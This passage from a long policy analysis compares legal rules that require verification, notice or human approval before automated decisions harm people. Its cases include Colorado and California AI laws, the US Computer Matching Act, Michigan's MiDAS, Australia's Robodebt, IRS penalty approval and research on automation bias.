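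Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, whether an authority may fully automate a decision depends on the legal rule it is applying. A law must permit the automation, and the decision must involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying a vague term. For instance, software could calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it could not decide by itself whether to waive the fee "in cases of hardship" if the law leaves that to the official.

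This trigger has the advantage that lawyers can settle the question by reading the statute before anyone builds the system. But section 35a covers only full automation, so it does not restrict a score that an official consults. It also does not govern most tax or social benefit decisions, which fall under separate codes that allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

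### Colorado: a wide trigger and lighter duties

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The old law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), in May.

The new act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This standard is much broader than "principal basis" and covers systems with humans in charge.

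The act narrows its scope further by excluding tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a human reviewer. A summary that omits the one letter supporting an applicant could do as much damage as a bad score. The act also excludes fraud-prevention technology, whereas M-25-21 presumes that detecting benefit fraud is high-impact.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law removed the main duties to examine a system. The law firm Davis Polk's briefing *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* (2026) lists mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and the duty of reasonable care among the omissions. The legislature kept requirements for notice, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a way to correct wrong data, and human review.

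Only notice has to come before the system influences a decision. A company must tell people that it uses such a system, but a prominent link near the point of interaction is enough. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe the system's role. The person can ask for the decision to be reconsidered by a human with the authority to change it, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

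The state's rules fill in some of this. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required specific reasons, not just a reference to "internal standards or policies". It also required the date a subsidy cut takes effect. But a company had 30 days to send the disclosure, so it could make the cut first. The department adopted the final rules on 19 November. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence.

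The October draft of the rules included a presumption that some outputs materially influence a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department to narrow that presumption to match the statute. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to comply, but it also identified a weakness that matters to consumers. The department had promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" without saying which lesser violations it would ignore.

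Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, but the act does not void the underlying decision. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

Public benefits are on the act's list, but the act might not cover a welfare office. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Department of Law's view that the act does not apply to state and local governments. Under that view, a private company deciding access to a public benefit has to comply, but a county making the same decision does not.

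### California: a right to refuse, unless there is an appeal

California's rules on automated decisions start to apply on the same day as Colorado's, but with "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules are part of the state's consumer privacy law, which covers larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, but not government agencies. The rules cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and health care.

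The rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret the output;
- reviews it along with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to change the decision.

A business that uses covered technology must give notice beforehand and let people opt out. If someone opts out before the processing starts, the business may not start it for that person. This is a precondition that the affected person controls. But for most decisions, a business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal afterwards to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Some hiring, admissions and work-allocation systems have a separate exception to the opt-out.

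Businesses must also complete a risk assessment before using the technology for significant decisions. For uses already under way before 2026, they have until the end of 2027. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but the business itself decides whether they do.

To see how these triggers differ, suppose a clerk at a lender covered by each law refuses someone a loan after seeing a software-generated score.

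| Rule | The clerk follows the score and checks nothing else | The clerk weighs the score against the full file |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Covered | Covered only if the score is still a principal basis |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Covered only if the clerk still draws strongly on the score |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered if the score affects the outcome |
| California | Covered | Not covered if the clerk can interpret the score and change the result |

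Of the four triggers, Colorado's is the hardest to avoid by adding careful human review, but the law requires only a notice before the decision, which can be provided through a link.

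## Verification, notice and a chance to object before an adverse decision

Colorado's act requires companies to disclose that they use an automated system, but it doesn't require them to check the facts about a person before deciding against her. An older, narrower federal law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, does require that check when a government computer compares two sets of records and finds something suspicious. Federal agencies had been comparing records this way since at least 1977, when the welfare department compared the federal payroll with the welfare rolls to find employees receiving money they weren't owed.

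Matches like this produce false leads because two databases can disagree for innocent reasons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, relays an example from Alabama in *Computer Matching Act* (2014). The state used Social Security records to check the citizenship of applicants for public health insurance. In its first year, the match wrongly flagged over 1,000 children, who would have been refused coverage without verification. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a study for Congress's research service, quotes a House committee's reason for requiring verification: there can be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct".

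### From a match to a cut

The rule is in title 5, section 552a(p) of the U.S. Code. It applies when a government computer compares records to check who is eligible for a federal benefit, to recover overpayments, or to examine federal staff and payroll records. After a match flags someone, the agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny her payments, or take other adverse action against her because of the match, until three things have happened:

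1. The agency has independently verified the information, or its Data Integrity Board, an internal panel that oversees matching, has made a finding that takes the place of verification.
2. The person has received a notice that states the agency's findings and tells her that she can contest them.
3. The time for her to respond has run out. If the benefit programme has no response period of its own, she gets 30 days from the date the agency mails the notice.

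Verification means investigating the specific facts that an agency wants to use against a person. Where money is involved, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person could actually use it for their own purposes, and when they had it. For example, a bank match might show $9,000 in the name of a woman who is only a signatory on her father's account. The second check should catch that.

The board's alternative covers only information that identifies the person or gives the amount of benefit another agency pays her, and the board must have a "high degree of confidence" that the information is accurate. An agency's record of the pension it pays can qualify, but an employer's wage report can't. Congress added this option in 1990 and told OMB to issue guidance on it. OMB published a draft in 1991 but, as Ortiz found, never issued a final version.

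An emergency exception lets an agency act without waiting if it determines that public health or safety "may be adversely affected or significantly threatened" during the notice period. This might apply to a doctor who bills a federal programme and whose licence is listed as revoked in another database. The exception is wider than its purpose requires, because it removes the duty to verify as well as the duty to wait, even if a telephone call could settle the question in an hour.

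Before matching any records, the two agencies need a written agreement that describes the records, the expected savings and the procedure for verifying results. They must send it to Congress and publish a notice of the programme. A new matching programme therefore can't start until at least 60 days after the boards approve it.

### The clause as a formula

Let c stand for one proposed cut to one person's benefits, based on one match. As before, ¬cut(c) W q means that the cut may not happen until q does. The clause then takes three lines, all of which must hold:

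∀c: ¬cut(c) W (verify(c) ∨ board(c) ∨ danger(c))

∀c: ¬cut(c) W (notice(c) ∨ danger(c))

∀c: ¬cut(c) W (expire(c) ∨ danger(c))

- verify(c) is the agency completing its independent verification.
- board(c) is the Data Integrity Board making its finding.
- notice(c) is the person receiving the notice.
- expire(c) is the end of the response period.
- danger(c) is the agency determining that waiting would threaten public health or safety.

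Suppose Rosa receives $600 a month from a federal programme that has no response period of its own. The programme pays nothing for a month in which she earns more than $1,500. A match shows that an employer paid her $5,400 between October and December 2025. Spread evenly, that is $1,800 a month, which would put her over the limit in all three months, and she would owe $1,800. A caseworker gets her payslips and finds that she earned $4,200 in October, $1,200 in November and nothing in December. She was over the limit only in October, so the debt falls to $600. The agency plans to recover it by reducing her future payments.

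| Date in 2026 | Event | May the agency reduce her payments? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The match flags Rosa's wages | No |
| 16 March | The caseworker confirms the wages for each month | No, she has had no notice |
| 18 March | The agency mails a notice claiming $600 | No |
| 21 March | Rosa receives the notice | No, she has time to respond |
| 10 April | Rosa objects in writing | No |
| 16 April | The 30th day, counting the day of mailing | No |
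| 17 April | Rosa's letter is still unopened | **Yes** |

Rosa's letter explains that $3,000 of the October pay was for work she did in August, before she joined the programme. If the programme counts wages in the month a person earns them, she owes nothing. But section 552a(p) only makes the agency wait for the response period to end. It doesn't expressly make anyone decide the objection first. The programme's own rules may fill this gap, and for welfare *Goldberg* requires a hearing before the cut. In software, the repair is a fourth line:

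∀c: □(object(c) → (¬cut(c) W decide(c)))

Once Rosa objects, the gate now stays shut until someone has decided her objection.

A computer can check part of each condition, though never quite the whole of it.

| Condition | What a computer can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Who recorded it, when, and from what source | Whether the source was independent of the match |
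| Notice | Whether the agency mailed it and whether it came back | Whether Rosa could tell from it what to answer |
| Response period | How many days have passed | Whether illness or a late delivery justifies more time |
| Emergency | Whether an official recorded a determination | Whether the danger is real |

Verification is the hardest step to automate. A caseworker might "verify" Rosa's wages by looking them up again in the database that produced the match, and the log would show a completed check. Even calling the employer proves little if its payroll clerk typed the wrong Social Security number. Payslips or bank statements from Rosa would be better evidence, because they could contradict the employer's report.

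The 30-day notice period runs from mailing, but the statute also requires that the person "receives" the notice. If the post office returns Rosa's letter on day 20, a gate that only counts days will still open on day 30, even though she has not received the notice.

### Matches outside the Act

Some of the Act's ten exclusions are large. They exempt most tax matches, matches for criminal or civil investigations of named people, and, since 2010, matches by the Department of Health and Human Services to look for fraud, waste and abuse. The Act also doesn't cover comparisons with commercial data or comparisons that staff make by hand, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents.

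The Act's limits would matter in a case like HMRC's Child Benefit exercise. If a US agency had matched a federal benefit against another agency's travel records, section 552a(p) would have forbidden it to suspend payments based on the match alone, but the Act would not have applied if the agency had bought the same passenger lists directly from an airline.

Agencies also disagree about what the Act covers. GAO examined seven agencies and found that three thought the Act applied only to comparisons of two whole databases, while another three thought it also covered an official looking up one applicant in another agency's system. An applicant could therefore have a right to verification at one agency but not at another that ran the same sort of check. GAO asked OMB to settle the question, but in August 2017 OMB declined, saying that its guidance was already clear.

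Enforcement is weaker than the wording of the prohibition suggests. The main sanction is that an agency supplying records must stop if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification or notice. This depends on the supplier finding out, and it does not help someone who has already lost money. She can sue a federal agency whose violation harmed her, but she can get damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. Under the U.S. Code, she has no such claim against a state agency, although states run many federally funded benefits. The Code's criminal penalties cover unlawful disclosure, secret databases and obtaining records by false pretences, but not skipping verification.

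### The dispute over citizenship checks

The largest recent dispute over federal data matching concerns voters. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a system called SAVE, which for decades checked the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In May 2025, DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload their voter rolls in bulk. At least 25 states used the system, and it scanned at least 67 million registrations, according to AP's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026).

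Social Security records are a poor guide to citizenship, because they may still list someone as a foreigner years after she naturalises. In Travis County, Texas, an investigation found that a quarter of the people the system flagged as non-citizens had already proved their citizenship. DHS required states to contact anyone whose citizenship the system couldn't confirm and ask for proof. But this leaves voters to prove their citizenship, and some never answer. According to The Washington Times (2026), the judge cited evidence that officials had cancelled the valid registrations of wrongly flagged voters because they had not responded.

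Civil society groups sued, and in June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) set the expanded system aside, partly because the agencies hadn't invited public comment before launching it. The Privacy Act of 1974, which the matching law amended, requires an agency to publish any new use of its records and invite comments at least 30 days beforehand. DHS launched the new SAVE on 22 May 2025 but didn't publish its notice until 31 October, and the Social Security Administration published its own on 12 November. The government argued that people had been able to comment after the notices appeared, but the court held that a comment period opened after the launch couldn't satisfy a duty to hold one before it.

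The court did not need section 552a(p) to reach that result. The League of Women Voters (2026), the lead plaintiff, had also argued that the agencies broke the requirements for computer matching. That argument is hard to apply to voting, because the Act defines a matching programme by its link to federal benefits or federal personnel, and a place on the electoral roll is neither. Someone wrongly flagged as a voter would therefore probably lack the statutory right to independent verification that someone wrongly flagged while claiming rent support would have.

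In September 2026, the Supreme Court suspended the lower court's order against the government while the case continues (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law that protects the exchange of citizenship information with DHS "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, and thought that it probably overrides limits on disclosure elsewhere. This is awkward for anyone turning statutes into preconditions, because a clear requirement in one law can be overridden by a phrase in another, passed 22 years later, that never mentions it. However, the majority's reasoning is about sharing data, while section 552a(p) restricts what an agency does to a person afterwards, so the ruling leaves room to argue that a duty to verify would survive.

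The majority also accepted that a citizen suffers a legal injury if a false match forces her to prove her status. Notice and a chance to respond therefore burden people as well as protect them. An agency that verifies matches first can spare people that burden when it can correct a mistake itself.

### Michigan: a notice that contained no findings

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when a process formally provides notice and a chance to respond but nobody verifies anything. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' wage records. Until 2015, the system could issue a fraud finding against a person without any official looking at the case.

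The federal appeals court for Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' allegations as true because the case was at an early stage. When the software found a discrepancy, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant had stopped checking once her benefits ended. The questionnaire asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but did not explain why the agency suspected her. If she didn't reply within ten days, or gave an answer the software treated as unsatisfactory, the software issued a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

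A gate that only checked the log would have passed these cases, because each had a notice, a response period and an expiry date for that period. But the notice contained no findings, so an innocent person had nothing specific to contest, and the software treated her silence as evidence of fraud. The claimants also alleged that the system sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter. A person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could then appear to have earned wages while claiming. Rosa's payslips prevented this mistake, and an agency that had to confirm when a claimant received the income would have caught it.

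When the state reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, it reversed 85% of them. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But an error rate of 44% suggests that staff verified very little.

The courts took years to provide a remedy. In *Cahoo*, the appeals court let a due-process claim against agency officials proceed, holding that the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was already clearly established. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their due-process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after it switched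 the system on.

The federal matching law probably would not have helped with the central problem, because it covers comparisons that involve a federal database. Michigan was mostly comparing its own claims with wage reports from Michigan employers.

### Australia: an average treated as a fact

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare agency paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight, while the tax office recorded their annual income. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which the government expanded in 2016, software compared the two sets of income records. If they seemed inconsistent, it sent the person a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income. If she didn't supply other evidence, the software divided her annual income by 26 and calculated a debt as though she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

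A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, reporting her income correctly throughout. Her annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight she claimed benefits. To disprove this, she might need payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier.

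Robodebt gave people notice and time to respond, and its letters at least indicated that the issue was income, but it lacked verification. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that an averaged income could not by itself support her debt. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Under that settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in addition to refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

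In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law. The government went ahead without one. Unlike in Michigan, officials had the legal objection in writing before launch, but no approval step required them to resolve it.

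The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government. Under it, people would have a clear path to review, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts would be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. These measures are sensible, but most would help people after a decision or let outsiders find faults. They don't require an official to confirm the income behind a debt before the government raises it.

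The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. By mid-2025 the consultation had not led to a bill. A narrower change is already law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This requirement would not have prohibited Robodebt's income averaging.

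### Whether prior notice costs too much

Officials at six of the seven agencies GAO examined called the reviews required by American rules lengthy and demanding, and inspectors general at four said the approval process discouraged them from matching at all. These complaints are about getting permission for a whole matching programme, and they offer little evidence of how much work it takes to verify one person's record and write to her. Congress had already eased the approval process for some matches before GAO reported. A January 2013 law gave boards 60 days to review matches aimed at improper payments and let approvals last up to three years. None of the law's changes that GAO lists removes the individual's right to verification and notice.

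Reliable figures for the cost of those steps are scarce. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) reviewed 277 agreements in depth and found little support for the agencies' estimates of costs or benefits. Twenty years later, GAO still found that agencies left out important elements. Politicians sometimes cite large savings, such as $62 million a year for New York from one matching system, but they rarely also give the cost of checking the matches or the losses of people wrongly flagged.

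The cost of waiting depends partly on the kind of decision. While a benefit continues, waiting means paying ineligible people for longer. That was the objection to *Goldberg*, although in the Child Benefit case a month's notice would have cost only a small fraction of what HMRC saved. Waiting costs far less when the agency is collecting an old debt. Delaying the recovery of Rosa's $600 by 30 days costs the government about $2.50 in interest at 5% a year. MiDAS and Robodebt both pursued large numbers of old overpayments, so the agencies using them had very little to gain from speed.

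Verification costs more than waiting because it takes staff time. Before Robodebt, Australian officials carried out about 20,000 of these income reviews a year. At its height, the automated scheme started about that many a week, and the same staff could not have checked them all by hand. But the debts averaged about A$4,100 a person, so a proper check that took A$150 of an official's time would pay for itself even if only one person in twenty owed that much and repaid it.

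Some genuine debts would still go uncollected, because old payslips disappear and an agency would have to drop a debt if it couldn't confirm when the person earned the money. This is a fair reason to check sooner, while employers still have the records. An agency can also start with simple checks, like HMRC's simplified payroll check, and save its staff for the remaining cases. Under the American rule, though, the agency can use a simple check only to clear people. Before acting against anyone else, it must still investigate the particular facts it means to rely on.

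## Approval by a human official

A US rule on tax penalties has a stronger sanction than the Computer Matching Act's limited right to damages. Under section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not assess a penalty (formally record it as a debt) until the employee's immediate supervisor or a designated higher official has personally approved the "initial determination" in writing. Without that approval, the penalty is invalid, even if the taxpayer clearly deserved it. When an individual's case reaches court, the IRS must produce evidence of the approval.

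Congress created the rule in 1998 because it worried that agents were threatening people with unjustified penalties to make them settle. For every penalty p, it takes the same form as the *Goldberg* rule:

∀p: ¬assess(p) W approve(p)

But the section exempts certain additions to tax, such as those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". The second exception works as a trigger:

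∀p: ¬auto(p) → (¬assess(p) W approve(p))

If a computer produces the penalty by itself, auto(p) is true and nobody has to sign.

### Walquist v. Commissioner: the computer has no supervisor

Craig and Maria Walquist, a Minnesota couple, reported $94,114 of income for 2014 and deducted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", which is not a real deduction. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment benefits, and an IRS program flagged the return by comparing it with other records. In July 2017 the program sent them a letter proposing $13,832 of extra tax and a 20% penalty of $2,766. They didn't reply. Five weeks later, without any IRS employee having reviewed the penalty, the program sent them a notice of deficiency, the formal notice that a taxpayer can challenge in the US Tax Court.

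The U.S. Tax Court upheld the penalty in *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019). This flat 20% penalty applies when the understated tax exceeds $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater, so the program needed only arithmetic to apply it. The judge added that the approval rule could hardly apply anyway, because no "individual" had made the determination and someone would have had to identify the computer's immediate supervisor.

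The court also reasoned that a penalty no human has reviewed can't be used as a bargaining chip. That is true, but a supervisor can also catch mistakes, and the Walquists' notice contained one. The program had calculated the tax without accounting for the income that remained on their return after the bogus deduction. The IRS conceded the error only after the couple went to court, and the correction reduced the tax by $1,612 and the penalty by $322. If they had ignored the notice, they would have owed the higher amounts.

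The Department of Justice has since told the Supreme Court, in its *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026), that supervisory approval is a check against erroneous penalties. If so, it is hard to see why a program's errors need less checking than an employee's.

*Walquist* was also a poor case for settling the question, because nobody seriously argued for human review. The couple had no lawyer, argued that US currency isn't "lawful money", and failed to appear for trial. The court fined them $12,500 for frivolous arguments.

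The exception now covers penalties that depend on more than arithmetic. A later ruling (Tax Notes, *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*) applied it to a penalty under section 6721(e) for intentionally disregarding a duty to file certain returns. The taxpayer had not answered a letter, so a program in effect determined his intentions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent watchdog inside the IRS, objects to automated negligence penalties for a similar reason. Negligence depends on whether someone made a reasonable attempt to comply, and a person who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith owes no penalty, but a program cannot establish either point from a mismatch between two income figures.

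People with complicated returns are more likely to face a human auditor, and therefore to get a supervisor's review. A commentary in Tax Notes criticized this for "protecting most those who need it least". Another Tax Notes commentary argued that automatic penalties against poor taxpayers are final in practice, and that Congress should change the law because its wording left the court little choice. Anyone who receives a notice of deficiency can still petition the Tax Court within 90 days, but a person without a lawyer may not manage to.

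### The reply that brings a supervisor back

A taxpayer can usually get human review by answering the IRS's first letter. Under the agency's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), a penalty stops being automatic if the taxpayer challenges it or the tax behind it, and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the agency issues the notice of deficiency or assesses the penalty. A reply that only asks for more time doesn't count as a challenge.

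If the taxpayer objects and nobody reads her letter, the penalty still counts as automatic and needs no approval. A commenter on the draft rules pointed this out and asked the IRS to drop the second condition. The IRS replied that its policy of giving evidence "full and fair consideration" should prevent such cases, and that its handling of letters was outside the scope of the rules. It also argued that if no employee had been involved, there would be no supervisor to ask. That follows from the wording of the statute, but it means that the agency can avoid the approval requirement by leaving letters unread. The commenter's proposal was better because the taxpayer's objection alone would have required human review.

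### When the approval has to come

The only deadline that section 6751(b) sets for a supervisor to approve a penalty is the penalty's assessment. If a taxpayer challenges a notice of deficiency, the IRS assesses the penalty only after the Tax Court's decision becomes final, when the supervisor can no longer refuse it. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court reasoned that a supervisor can approve a penalty only while she is still free to refuse it. It therefore held that she must approve the penalty no later than the date of the notice, or of the court filing if the IRS first raises the penalty there.

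Other courts chose different moments. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) traces the early cases, and the Department of Justice's brief covers the later ones.

| Ruling | Latest time for approval |
|---|---|
| *Chai*, Second Circuit, 2017 | The notice of deficiency |
| *Clay*, Tax Court, 2019 | Before the first formal letter offering an appeal within the IRS |
| *Laidlaw's*, Ninth Circuit, 2022 | Before assessment, or before the supervisor loses the power to refuse, if that is earlier |
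| *Kroner*, Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Before assessment |
| *Swift*, Fifth Circuit, 2025 | The same as *Laidlaw's* |

A programmer would have to write a different formula for almost every row. For example, *Clay* needs ¬letter(p) W approve(p), while *Kroner* needs ¬assess(p) W approve(p). A log that satisfies the *Kroner* formula can easily violate the *Clay* formula.

The *Swift* case shows that an agent's recommendation of a penalty and a supervisor's approval may be only days apart. Bernard Swift, a Texas doctor, and his wife had deducted more than $6 million in premiums paid to insurance companies he had set up. On 31 December 2015, an IRS agent wrote to their lawyer recommending a 20% penalty for each of two years. The agent's supervisor signed the approval on Monday 4 January, one business day later, and the IRS sent the notice of deficiency in March. The Swifts argued that the supervisor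 should have signed before the letter went out. The Tax Court found the letter too informal to require prior approval, and the Fifth Circuit held that the supervisor had signed in time regardless of the letter.

In 2024 the IRS issued regulations in an attempt to end the confusion over when a supervisor must approve a penalty. If the Tax Court can review the penalty before assessment, the supervisor must approve it by the day the IRS mails the notice. If the IRS first raises the penalty in court, the supervisor must approve it by then. For other penalties, the supervisor has until assessment.

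The best argument for an earlier deadline is that a threat puts pressure on the taxpayer as soon as he hears it. In one example in the regulations, a supervisor validly approves a penalty after the taxpayer has agreed to it and signed the papers. The IRS answers that no court has ever found an employee using a penalty as a bargaining chip. That is weak evidence, since a taxpayer who settles under pressure has little reason to sue. The better answer, from the court in *Kroner*, is that an agent is less likely to bluff if he knows that a supervisor will check his work later.

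An early deadline also seems workable. The taxpayers' *Reply Brief* (2026) in another case, *Battat*, pointed out that the IRS had put one in its own manual. The Department of Justice described a similar instruction, which the IRS deleted in October 2025, as a way to avoid litigation while the agency fought the Tax Court's rule.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Swift* in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026). A week later it turned down *Battat*, which concerned a $345,000 penalty, according to Law360's *Stanley Battat, et ux., Petitioners v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026). The Swifts had claimed that the appeals courts were split over whether the deadline for a supervisor's approval is the notice, the assessment or the loss of the supervisor's discretion. The government replied that the supervisor in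 their case had met all three deadlines. The disagreement may matter less now that the Tax Court has adopted the rule from *Laidlaw's* in a case involving a company called CSC, which Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Approval, Reasoned Decision Making, and the Limits of APA Review* (2025) describes.

### What a signature proves

CSC also argued that the supervisor's signature wasn't enough by itself, but the Tax Court refused to make the IRS demonstrate "the depth or comprehensiveness of the supervisor's review". The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written supervisory approval requirement for penalty* explains that any writing that shows an intent to approve is enough. Under the regulations, the writing doesn't need a signature or any particular words.

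According to Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025), some commenters asked the IRS to require electronic signatures with automatic timestamps because they were worried about backdating, which the earlier case *Lakepoint* had brought to attention. The IRS agreed that timestamps may be good practice but refused to make them compulsory, because the statute requires only that approval be in writing. This is a serious gap, because a gate can't verify that approval came before the deadline if the approver can enter the date herself.

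### Two people for a face match

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties on this class of high-risk system.

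The word "separately" makes this stricter than the American tax rule. But the Act's preamble suggests that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that an automatic log of both confirmations could be sufficient evidence. There is also a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which can do without the second person if the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are among the most likely users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

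### Approval for refusals only

American rules on health insurance often require a human to make decisions to refuse care, but not decisions to approve it. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review denials made on those grounds. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse.

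For each request r, the rule is ¬deny(r) W clinician(r). Software can still approve requests on its own, because a scan approved by mistake costs the insurer money, while one refused by mistake may harm the patient's health, and she may be too ill to appeal.

Reviewing only refusals also leaves staff more time for the cases where they matter most. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that claims at state unemployment offices rose to as much as 33 times their normal level during the pandemic. One state estimated it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. Across the country, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money during much of 2020. If officials have to sign every grant, plainly eligible people wait in the same queue as everyone else.

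Federal rules on public benefits do not consistently limit human approval to refusals. In 2021 the Department of Labor required civil servants to make eligibility decisions in unemployment insurance, both approvals and refusals, and barred automated findings of fraud. Its 2012 handbook, however, accepts some automated decisions if the facts lead to only one conclusion. For food assistance, a study commissioned by the federal agency in charge concluded that software may prepare a case but a civil servant must make the final decision on every one. Ho and colleagues observe that the regulation the study relied on does not contain the words "final decision".

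Requiring an official to sign off on refusals but not approvals has two main weaknesses. Nobody checks the cases that the software approves by mistake. Also, if the official doesn't sign a refusal, the patient is left waiting, unless the law treats overdue requests as approved.

Money can also influence the reviewer. The companies in the Medicare trial earn a share of the money the programme saves by not paying for care they judge inappropriate, so the clinician who signs a refusal works for a business that profits from it.

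### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Rules that require an official's approval assume that the official will notice when the software is wrong. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on this assumption and argued that it is mostly false. People tend to defer to a recommendation, and when they override one, they often make the result worse. Green also argued that human approval makes a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its reviewers can oversee a system effectively before adopting it.

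Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. Several experiments have measured it by giving people recommendations the researchers knew were wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct suggestions. The sample is small, but the doctors were qualified and had just been taught about the tool's limits.

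*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a more extreme result in hiring decisions. In the study, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations. Those who worked without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants were not recruiters filling real jobs, so they had less reason to resist the recommendations.

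In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people were 25 percentage points more accurate with the assistant than without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A later experiment tested whether better incentives would help. Payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved performance, but a faulty assistant still made people less accurate. Solving puzzles is very different from reviewing benefit files, but an official who approves files all day rarely gets paid for accuracy or learns which ones were wrong.

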